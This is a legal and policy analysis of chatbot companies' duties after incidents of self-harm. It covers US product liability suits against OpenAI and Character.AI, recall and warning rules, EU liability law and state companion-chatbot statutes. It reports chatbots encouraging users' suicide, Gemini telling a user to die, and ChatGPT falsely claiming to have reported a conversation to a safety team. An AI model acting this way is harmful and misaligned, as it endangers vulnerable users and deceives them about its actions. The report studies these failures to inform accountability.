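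Press coverage has not made every user aware of the danger, though OpenAI might argue that it has. A person can read about Adam Raine and still think the fault affected only older versions or only teenagers. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI's acknowledgement. According to The San Francisco Focal, his father, Charbel, told reporters that the family had never worried about ChatGPT and that Mathias would not have touched it had he known of the risk. We can't know whether a warning would have changed anything for Mathias, but his father's account shows that a post on a company's website may do little to inform the people who need to know.

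A user who gets a warning can stop using the chatbot, show the conversation to someone or ask for help. Someone in crisis may do none of these, so a warning is no substitute for putting them in touch with a person.

Before emailing a warning, employees would have to check the classifier's flags. A court should count that work as part of the burden of warning, but the burden is still small compared with the risk that someone will die. A general notice to all users would avoid the problem of mistaken flags, but many would dismiss it as they do a cookie banner.

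If a court treats the chatbot as a product, its provider thus meets the four conditions better than most manufacturers do. But section 10 requires only a warning of the danger, whereas a decent response would also include an apology, an explanation of the cause and an offer of help. The provider is liable only if its failure to warn led to further harm, so Al Nowatzki, who was never in danger, would have no claim however badly Nomi's staff had treated him.

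Section 10 also fits ChatGPT awkwardly because General Motors sold each Buick once, while OpenAI supplies ChatGPT afresh each time someone opens it. For a current user, a court may not need section 10, because the ordinary duty to warn arguably applies to every new conversation. Section 10 matters most for people who have stopped using ChatGPT but may still be thinking about what it wrote.

### Recalls, and dangers a company has created

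Section 11 of the same Restatement, on recalls, is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government agency has specifically ordered a recall, or if the seller started one voluntarily and then did it carelessly. The drafters worried that juries would otherwise order companies to replace every old product whenever a safer one appeared. For a chatbot, the closest thing to a recall is withdrawing the model. A company that voluntarily withdraws a model would have to do so with reasonable care, which could include care for users who have come to depend on it.

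One older rule doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is a product. Under section 321 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), someone who realises that an earlier act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to stop that risk from taking effect, even if the act seemed safe at the time. The rule fits a company that releases a model in good faith and later learns that it has encouraged a user to die, because the company has created a danger that may continue after the conversation ends.

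Section 322 applies when someone knows, or has reason to know, that they have physically injured another person and left them helpless and in danger of further harm. They must then take reasonable care to prevent that harm, even if they were not at fault for the injury. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist has to stop. The section would rarely apply to a chatbot company, which usually doesn't learn of an injury until others are already helping. The clearest exception would be when a user tells the chatbot that they have already begun a suicide attempt.

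| Rule | What it requires | California's position |
|---|---|---|
| Section 10 | A warning after the sale, if the four conditions hold | A similar duty exists under ordinary negligence law |
| Section 11 | A careful recall, after a government order or a voluntary start | Broader: a jury may find that a reasonable company would have recalled or repaired the product without either |
| Section 321 | Reasonable care to stop a danger one has created | Courts recognise a duty for people who create a peril |
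| Section 322 | Reasonable care for someone one has injured and left helpless | The state's Supreme Court relied on it in a 1953 hit-and-run case |

California law on recalls is unusually demanding. In *Hernandez v. Badger Construction Equipment* (1994), a case about a crane, an appeal court held that failing to run an adequate campaign to fix products already sold could be negligent, apart from any fault in the design. The state's model jury instructions include a claim of this kind. A San Francisco jury could therefore be asked whether OpenAI should have withdrawn or repaired GPT-4o sooner, even though no regulator had ordered it to.

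The California case closest to the ChatGPT cases may be *Tresemer v. Barke* (1978). A doctor had fitted a woman with the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that later proved dangerous. She alleged that he learned of the danger and never told her, and the court let her sue. The doctor had records of his patients, as OpenAI has records of ChatGPT's users. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor owes duties to a patient that a software company doesn't owe to a user.

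These rules have one practical advantage over a claim of defective design, because a company can warn people about a danger without knowing why it exists. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that developers often can't trace a chatbot's reply to a particular design choice, which makes it hard to identify the defect or propose a better design.

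### What the Garcia ruling decided

In the most cited ruling on chatbots and suicide, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, decided in May 2025 which parts of Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI could go ahead. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway didn't decide whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell Setzer's death or whether the company had been careless.

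Accounts of the ruling differ mostly because some present a provisional answer as final. Conway accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She did not rule that it wasn't, so headlines saying that chatbots have no free speech rights overstated the ruling.

She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app itself, such as a missing age check, and not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its replies. An incident of the kind this report covers consists of what the chatbot wrote, so a lawyer would have to trace the message to a design fault, such as a filter that failed to stop it.

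Conway dismissed Garcia's claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on her but allowed the main product liability and negligence claims. She also declined to dismiss Google or Character.AI's founders. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represented Garcia, treats the decision on the founders as a warning to executives at other companies. That may be right, though Conway decided only that the founders had to remain in the case and did not rule on whether they were to blame.

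In July 2025 Conway refused to let the company take the questions to an appeals court early, and the case then settled. No higher court has reviewed her reasoning, and Judge Schulman does not have to follow it. The ruling does not address what a company owes a user after an incident.

### Obstacles in California

In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". If Schulman agrees, the families lose their strict liability claims, and section 10 no longer applies directly. California's courts have tended to be sceptical of treating words as products. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeal court held that the ideas in a book were not a product. The court suggested that software might be different. ChatGPT is software that produces text, so each side can cite the decision in its favour.

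The families could still win if the court rejects their argument that ChatGPT is a product. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), a similar group of lawsuits, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims against social media companies but allowed a negligence claim. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) notes that a California jury found social media companies liable in March 2026 for harm to a young user. Sections 321 and 322 apply to both services and products, so calling ChatGPT a service would not by itself defeat claims under them.

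OpenAI could also argue that free speech protects ChatGPT's replies. That argument would be stronger against a rule that punished the company when its chatbot discussed suicide in a novel than against one that required it to tell users about a known fault, since the government can usually require businesses to give customers plain facts about a product's dangers. Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, is a weaker defence when the company's own software wrote the message.

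Causation is the hardest obstacle. Older California law often treated suicide as breaking the link between a defendant's carelessness and a death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeal court held that if a defendant had intended to cause serious distress, it was enough that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, but if the defendant had only been negligent, the claim generally failed unless the person could no longer control the impulse to die. That distinction, which may still matter, gives the Raines one reason besides higher damages to allege intentional misconduct, though proving that OpenAI intended to distress its users would be very difficult.

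A claim that the company failed to warn a user after an incident requires different proof of causation, because the family must show that a warning would probably have helped. That could be easier to prove if the user later told a friend that they trusted ChatGPT's judgement, and almost impossible if they died an hour after the harmful reply.

Finally, OpenAI may deny that it had any duty to act, as it has in a Florida case over a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen the gunman's plans and had no obligation to give a warning that might have stopped him. There is a reasonable case for this, since the victims were strangers to OpenAI and a company that had to predict its users' crimes would probably report many innocent people. The argument is weaker when ChatGPT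 has encouraged a user to die, because the victim is OpenAI's own user and OpenAI can read what ChatGPT wrote without having to predict anything.

OpenAI's best authority in the suicide cases may be *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to send him to a psychiatrist. The judges didn't want to discourage people from offering informal help, and the same worry applies to chatbots that many users find comforting. But the case protects a helper who did too little, so it is much less useful to a company whose chatbot approved of a user's suicide plan.

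### When a later fix becomes evidence

California's Evidence Code section 1151 bars plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after an injury to prove negligence. Without this rule, companies would have a reason to leave faults unrepaired, because a jury might see a repair as an admission of negligence.

The protection does not apply to strict liability claims. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the maker of a vehicle had replaced an aluminium gearbox housing with a stronger iron one after an accident. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the replacement. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer was unlikely to put off an improvement, and risk hundreds more injuries, just to deprive one plaintiff of evidence. Ten years later the court applied the same rule to warnings that a company had added after an accident. In federal court, however, Federal Rule of Evidence 407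 excludes later measures even when the plaintiff is trying to prove a defect. A change to ChatGPT could therefore be admissible before Schulman in state court but not before Seeborg in federal court, though both are in the same city.

If OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service defeats the strict liability claims, the evidence rule for negligence applies, and more evidence of the company's later fixes is kept out of court.

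Both rules protect only measures taken after the event in question. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raines sued, so in Adam's case the controls were a later measure. They were already in place when Mathias Habib died. His family's lawyers could therefore use them to argue that OpenAI understood the danger to teenagers by then, and OpenAI could use them to show that it had acted on that danger. Each fix so loses its legal protection in cases over later harm, but doing nothing wouldn't help a company, since ignoring a known danger looks far worse to a jury.

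Explaining a failure is riskier for a company than fixing it. Federal courts have mostly held that the rule protects the repair but not the investigation that led to it. A written finding that a model gave approving replies to suicide plans after several hours of conversation could be strong evidence in the next lawsuit. Companies often ask lawyers to direct such investigations so that the results stay confidential, and sharing them with a family can forfeit that protection. This probably explains some of the companies' silence toward families. California's apology law helps little because it protects expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault.

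The law could reduce the conflict by protecting a prompt, factual notice to an affected user the way it protects repairs made after an accident. The user would still have the transcript, which is better evidence of what happened than any letter. Until then, a company's lawyers have to weigh the risk of a candid letter against the risk of silence. The duty to warn should change their advice, because once the company knows about a fault, each further week of silence may count as separate negligence.

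### What the plaintiffs want

All the families want damages, and most also want court orders that would change ChatGPT. In their original complaint, the Raines asked for age checks, parental controls, refusals that users can't get around, alerts to parents, and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm or suicide methods. They also asked for prominent warnings about psychological dependence and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Tech Justice Law says Kate Fox, whose husband, Joe Ceccanti, died at 48, is seeking money and an order to protect other people.

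The independent audits that the Raines want would help outsiders judge whether OpenAI had kept its promises. Ending every conversation about self-harm, which they also request, would be a mistake for the same reasons as the hard stop that Nowatzki wanted from Nomi. None of their requests would require OpenAI to search its logs, contact users who had already received encouragement to die, or tell a family what its investigation had found.

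Courts can order a company to tell people the truth. In 2006 an American judge ordered tobacco companies to publish statements correcting decades of deception about smoking. The companies appealed repeatedly, and the statements didn't appear until November 2017. A similar order against a chatbot company could require it to notify affected users, with a clinician approving the wording and an outside monitor checking that the notices went out. An 11-year delay would make such notices nearly useless to someone in danger now, so a voluntary agreement to send them early in the case would help more.

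Judges can move much faster in an emergency. In the California case of a woman who feared her former partner, the week after she sued, a judge ordered that his ChatGPT account stay blocked, Bloomberg Law reported. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account when it was first told of the situation, but her lawyer accused the company of refusing to act for months. A court could act as quickly to preserve a conversation log after a suicide or to stop a companion chatbot from messaging a child.

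Plaintiffs' lawyers have begun to study remedies in their own right. Tech Justice Law (2026) published *Designing Technology Remedies* in May and filed three more suits against OpenAI in October. The families' demands will matter most if OpenAI offers to settle, as Character.AI did. A family could then insist on an explanation and a notice to other users as well as a payment, though after years of litigation it may be hard to delay settling for the sake of strangers.

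### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union has passed legislation that settles several questions still open in the San Francisco litigation. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older ChatGPT models will generally stay under the previous rules, but a new model, or an old one that OpenAI changes substantially, could fall under the directive.

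| Question | California, early December 2026 | The new EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot a product? | Undecided | Yes, software counts, including software that runs in the cloud |
| Does psychological harm count? | Depends on the claim | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
| What about faults that arise after release? | Mainly a matter of negligence | The maker can be liable while it still controls the software |
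| Can the injured person see the company's records? | Yes, once a lawsuit reaches that stage | Yes, if the claim is plausible |
| Can the company's terms of use limit liability? | Disputed | No |

Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not carelessness. Psychological harm counts as damage only if it is medically recognised, which would probably exclude a user who slept badly for a week after a chatbot told him to die. Diagnosed depression that worsened could qualify, although proving that the chatbot contributed would be difficult.

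Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the software is still under its control and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. OpenAI could not use this defence if an update after launch made ChatGPT more likely to express approval of suicide. If an app is built on another company's model, the injured person may be able to claim against both companies.

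Access to evidence may be the most important change for families. Courts in many European countries have traditionally given people little power to obtain an opponent's documents. Under the directive, someone who shows that their claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claim is likely to be right but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

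Viktoria lived in Poland, and her conversations in July 2025 came too early for the new directive. Had they taken place in 2027 with a new model, her transcript would probably have made a claim plausible. She could then have asked a Polish court to make OpenAI disclose the findings of its safety review, which her data protection rights might not cover. She would also have needed a doctor to confirm that the messages had made her illness worse.

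European rules are also more lenient toward a company that improves its product. A court cannot find a chatbot defective merely because a better version came out later, though it can consider a recall or other safety intervention. Companies therefore have less reason to delay a fix.

The directive gives people a right to compensation for harm but does not itself require anyone to tell them they have been harmed. Its three-year limit for starting a claim generally runs from the day the injured person knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A final cut-off also applies, usually ten years after the product went on the market. A user who never learns that a chatbot's reply was a malfunction could lose the right to claim without knowing they had it.

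## Companion chatbot laws: what they require after a failure

A product liability claim starts with an injured person who knows enough to sue. A statute can instead require the company to find the people its product has harmed and tell them. Since 2025, several American states and China have adopted rules for companion chatbots. Most of these rules apply before anything goes wrong or while the user is in crisis. The clearest exception is a California duty that begins in July 2027 and covers only children.

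### California's SB 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service or productivity, ordinary smart speakers, and video game characters that can't discuss subjects like self-harm. Its duties fall on the "operator", the company that offers the chatbot to Californians, even if another firm built the model.

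Nomi, Replika and Character.AI clearly fit this definition. ChatGPT probably does too, since people like Viktoria don't use it only for productivity, but OpenAI could dispute that. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that a definition based on what a system can do may cover general assistants even if companionship isn't their main purpose.

An operator can't let its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include giving users who express suicidal thoughts a notice that refers them to a crisis service. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation.

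| Provision of SB 243 | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Protocol, with details published | Before a failure |
| Referral to a crisis service | During the conversation, if the user expresses suicidal thoughts |
| Annual report | After the year ends, whether or not anything failed |
| Right to sue | After an injury |

The referral, like OpenAI's alerts, depends on what the user writes. Vidhay Reddy was doing homework and had expressed no wish to harm himself when Gemini told him to "please die". A companion chatbot could write the same to a user in California without triggering the referral.

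It is also unclear whether a harmful reply breaks the law. The law requires operators to "maintain" a protocol, and a company could publish a sensible one while its chatbot occasionally told someone to die. A court might decide that a protocol that fails in practice isn't being maintained, but a company would argue that no filter is perfect.

### An annual report that leaves out the failures

From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to users' suicidal ideation and for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions. They don't have to count how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm. The report may "include only the information listed", so a company that wanted to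 disclose those incidents would have to do it elsewhere.

Earlier versions of the bill required more. In July 2025, the bill would have required operators to report how often suicidal ideation arose, whether the user expressed it or the chatbot prompted it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. The trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill at that stage. Another analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243*, describes a version that required a separate count of how often a chatbot "brought up suicidal ideation or actions" and regular independent audits. The separate count and the audits were both dropped, and the final Senate analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), notes that Assembly amendments significantly narrowed the bill.

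The deleted count of how often chatbots brought up suicide would have been a poor measure. It would have included chatbots asking a despairing user "Are you thinking about suicide?", which is good practice. Companies might have trained their chatbots to avoid the question to keep the number low. A count of replies that encouraged self-harm, checked by human reviewers, wouldn't have discouraged chatbots from asking.

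Readers can learn very little from the count of referrals. In the earlier illustration, 1.2 million conversations a week contain suicidal signs, and 1,200 of those contain encouragement. If every one of the 1.2 million produced a referral, the company would report 62.4 million referrals a year. It would report the same number if the encouraging replies rose from 62,400 a year to 624,000. A rise in referrals could mean that the software had improved, that more people had joined or that users were more distressed, and readers could not tell which from the report.

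California's SB 243 does not require anyone to tell the affected user that the chatbot malfunctioned. The law does let people sue if a violation injures them. They can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees, and can ask for a court order. The fixed sum helps people who have no medical bills to show, but a user who never learns of the malfunction is unlikely to claim it.

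### Adam's Law and the duty to notify a parent

In September 2026, California passed a second law, this one for children. SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine. His parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward", according to *A Victory for Children*, published by Senator Steve Padilla's office. OpenAI, which is still fighting them in court, also supported the law, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

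Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or both. An operator can therefore meet this requirement without ever contacting parents. This is weaker than Lecher's description, which says operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

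The operator has stronger duties once it knows that a child user has died or seriously self-harmed. It must notify a parent as soon as practicable. It must also preserve the conversations that indicate self-harm, or a risk of it, in an exportable form for at least three years, and it can't delete the account during that time. The duty to preserve also applies once the operator has warned a parent about an imminent threat. A family might therefore be able to obtain the company's copy of the chats even if the child's phone was lost or locked.

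The duty is ambiguously worded. It arises when the operator knows that a child has died or self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot. This could mean that the operator learned of the harm from the conversations, or that the conversations led to it. The second reading would be much worse for families, because a company could avoid the duty by denying causation, as OpenAI does in the Raine case. The first reading is more natural when a child survives, but a child who has died can't report the death to the chatbot.

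The law also doesn't specify what the notice should contain. Parents usually know that their child has died, but they may not know that the child had been talking to a chatbot or what the chatbot wrote, so a notice that left this out would be almost useless.

The exception for dangerous parents appears only in the rule on imminent threats. The rule that applies after serious self-harm requires the operator to notify a parent "if practicable" and doesn't mention violent parents. A court might read "practicable" broadly enough to excuse notification when a child has just described abuse at home, but the legislature could add the exception to this rule in one sentence.

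Under the law, only public prosecutors can enforce the duties to notify a parent and preserve records after harm. Penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for them, can sue over other duties, which cover the crisis protocol, the default settings and the measures against harmful replies.

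Two other provisions would have helped in earlier cases. Push notifications will be off by default for children, which should limit the kind of message that reached Nowatzki the morning after his chat. Operators must also provide a way for outsiders, such as a parent or teacher, to report an incident, though operators don't have to reply. The attorney general must set up a separate complaints system by 2028.

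Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's protections for minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break. Because it sets no later date for the deletion, those protections presumably end in January 2027. Most of the replacements start in July, which seems to leave a six-month gap. Another bill to amend SB 243, SB 300, had passed the Senate 38–0 and was before an Assembly committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026).

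### New York's two laws

New York's first AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect users' suicidal ideation and refer those users to crisis services (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, 2025). The law does not address chatbots that encourage suicide, require annual reports or give individuals a right to sue. It covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and sustaining a personal dialogue, so it may not cover ChatGPT.

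Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much broader law on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers minors' use of almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans features that generate outputs endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide or self-harm. Of the American laws discussed here, it comes closest to making the harmful reply itself an offence. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, and must run a website for complaints. A company can't use its terms of service to escape liability under the law, a defence OpenAI has tried in the Raine case.

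Parts of this law could make a decent response harder. It bans chatbots from using information about a minor's mental health that they acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, appear to do this. If a 15-year-old told a chatbot on Monday that she wanted to die, it might have to treat her on Tuesday as though she had never mentioned it. California's limits on chatbot memory avoid this problem by exempting information needed to keep a child safe.

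The law also bans unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. A chatbot therefore couldn't ask the next day how the minor was feeling, though an employee still could. I think an employee, not the chatbot, should check in after an incident, but New York's attorney general should use her rulemaking power to protect safety notes.

Courts can also order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on it. A judge should make sure families have copies of the conversations before signing such an order.

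In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Gluck told LaCasse that the law's terms are broad and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. This criticism is fair for the ban on flattery but much less persuasive for the ban on promoting suicide, which has fewer difficult cases.

### Oregon and Washington

Twelve states had passed some form of consumer chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and improve on SB 243 in different ways.

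Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to plan a further intervention, based on clinical best practice, for users who remain suicidal after a referral. Nepal and colleagues found chatbots that stopped recommending help once a user had declined it, a weakness this requirement addresses. But the bill doesn't define the intervention, so an operator might comply by giving the user a second phone number.

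Oregon also requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from misrepresenting its capabilities to a minor. That could cover a false claim to have reported a conversation to a safety team, like the one ChatGPT made to Allan Brooks. Brooks was an adult, though, and Oregon's definition of a companion, which resembles New York's first definition, might not include ChatGPT. Still, this is the only provision in these four states that seems to cover a chatbot's false statements about what will happen after an incident.

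The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires an operator to implement its protocol as well as maintain it. The protocol must include reasonable measures to prevent content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. A user harmed by a chatbot whose operator ignored its own protocol should therefore have a clearer case in Washington than in California.

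Both states' reporting rules repeat California's mistake. Oregon's annual report and Washington's public notice must give the number of referrals but need not mention replies that encouraged self-harm. Individuals can sue in both states, and Morgan Lewis warns in *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) that this will increase companies' litigation risk.

### China: bringing in a person

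China's draft rules rely much more on human intervention. The Cyberspace Administration of China published them in December 2025 to cover AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation and the company would have to try to reach the user's guardian or emergency contact. Minors and elderly people would have to name such a contact when they signed up. The draft also prohibited services from encouraging, glorifying or hinting at suicide.

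The final measures came out in April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. They appear to keep the duty to intervene and contact someone but drop the explicit requirement that a human take over.

If so, cost may be part of the reason. If each of the 1.2 million people who show explicit suicidal signs on ChatGPT in a week needed 15 minutes with a trained person, OpenAI would need about 7,500 full-time staff. An app with a million weekly users would need nine or ten, more than the whole staff of Nomi's maker. If a person took over only when the chatbot had encouraged self-harm, the 1,200 conversations a week in the earlier illustration would require about eight full-time staff, plus people to check the flags. A law could reasonably start with those conversations, because the company's own product has added to the danger in them.

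The duty to call a guardian or emergency contact has the same drawbacks as OpenAI's alerts, which also depend on what the user writes.

### Reporting serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to a regulator, but few companion chatbots count as high-risk. A serious incident includes a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The maker must report it within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit and policing, but not ordinary companion apps. A therapy chatbot that counts as a medical device might be high-risk, but its maker would report a death under the medical device rules instead. The EU has also agreed to postpone most of the high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

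Under a separate duty in the Act, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it treats as a systemic risk, must track serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude very probably qualify.

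The duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office began in August 2025, a month after ChatGPT's messages to Viktoria. A similar case today might have to be reported if the user's illness became seriously worse and the messages were a likely cause. OpenAI would make the report, and the user might not be told. If the same messages did not harm the user, there would be no serious incident to report. English hospitals have a wider duty of candour, which also covers events that could lead to serious harm. A small company that trains its own companion model would almost certainly fall below the threshold for reporting to the AI Office.

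### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia's codes, described earlier in connection with Nomi, require crisis information and a way to complain, but not that a company tell a user its chatbot caused harm.

Britain's Online Safety Act has a more useful complaints process. Services covered by the Act must let users complain about illegal content, which can include encouragement of suicide, and must take appropriate action. Codes from the regulator, Ofcom, recommend that a company acknowledge each complaint and say roughly when it will decide. That is more than the vague "several days or weeks" that Viktoria's mother got. But the Act mainly covers services where users share content with one another, so it is more likely to cover Character.AI's user-made characters than a private conversation with ChatGPT. In February 2026 the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the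 Act's rules on illegal content.

### The laws against the five duties

| Law | Detect harmful replies | Apologise | Offer crisis help | Follow up | Disclose the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Screens users' messages | No | Yes | No | No |
| California, Adam's Law (children) | Reports from outsiders | No | Yes | No | To a parent, after death or serious self-harm |
| New York, 2025 law | Screens users' messages | No | Yes | No | No |
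| New York, 2026 law (minors) | Complaints to the attorney general | No | No | No | No |
| Oregon | Screens users' messages | No | Yes, with further intervention | No | No |
| Washington | Screens users' messages | No | Yes | No | No |
| China | Screens users' messages | No | Yes, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Makers of the largest models track serious incidents | No | No | No | To regulators |
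| Australia's codes | User complaints | No | Yes | No | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | User complaints | No | No | No | To Ofcom, if a coroner asks after a child's death |

None of the laws in the table requires an apology, which is defensible because an apology that a law forces from a company may not be worth much. The lack of required follow-up is harder to defend, given the evidence that calls and safety plans help some people. Even the laws that require crisis help would miss some users, because in each case the user's distress triggers the help.

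### Objections

These laws will probably make chatbots recite helpline numbers to anyone who mentions sadness, since a missed referral can lead to a lawsuit while an unnecessary one carries no penalty. Some users find the numbers dismissive and may stop reading them. If the duty to refer began when a chatbot encouraged self-harm, chatbots would make far fewer referrals, and each would be better justified.

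Companies also complain that the rules are vague. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* proposes clearer requirements and a narrow defence for companies that can show they complied in good faith. Such a defence could be valuable if it were available only to companies that had promptly told the affected user about the harmful reply, because their lawyers would then have a reason to recommend candour.

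Privacy is a stronger objection to some of these laws than to others. Under Adam's Law, a company may have to keep a child's most painful conversations for three years, and a parent will learn something about them. A 17-year-old could reasonably object to both. Telling the user about the chatbot's own reply intrudes on privacy much less, because the user has already read it.

Small companies have fewer people to do all this, and independent audits are expensive. California has exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the audits until 2032. That presumably covers the makers of Nomi and Replika, whose users may need outside scrutiny of the product more than ChatGPT's users do. A cheaper audit, limited to how a company handles reported incidents, would be a better compromise than no audit. Telling affected users is not a heavy burden for small companies, because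 those with few users will usually have few incidents.

The last objection is that states shouldn't regulate AI separately. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that President Trump has warned them not to. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for a federal law to override them, but he excluded child safety laws from that proposal. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. If Congress followed his proposal, Adam's Law and New York's law for minors would probably survive, while the parts of SB 243 that protect adults might not. A single national rule would be simpler for companies, and governors concede that Washington has more power to act. But a federal law that removed the states' rules without requiring anything of companies after an incident would leave adults with even less protection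 than they have now.

### Enforcement so far

New York Attorney General Letitia James does not appear to have brought a case under the state's 2025 law, which she enforces. When it took effect, she said she wouldn't hesitate to hold companies to account (WSHU, 2025). No court seems to have ruled on a claim under California's SB 243. That law names no public enforcer, but the state's attorney general could probably act on violations under California's unfair competition law.

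States have relied on older laws instead. Levy reports that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 did so under consumer protection statutes. These statutes are useful to prosecutors because they cover ChatGPT whether or not it counts as a companion chatbot, protect adults, and apply to conduct that predates the new laws. They also let a state challenge a company's safety claims about its chatbot, which SB 243 doesn't address.

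The lack of cases under the companion laws doesn't show that companies are complying. SB 243 is less than a year old and relies mainly on injured users to enforce it, and many of them won't know they have a claim.
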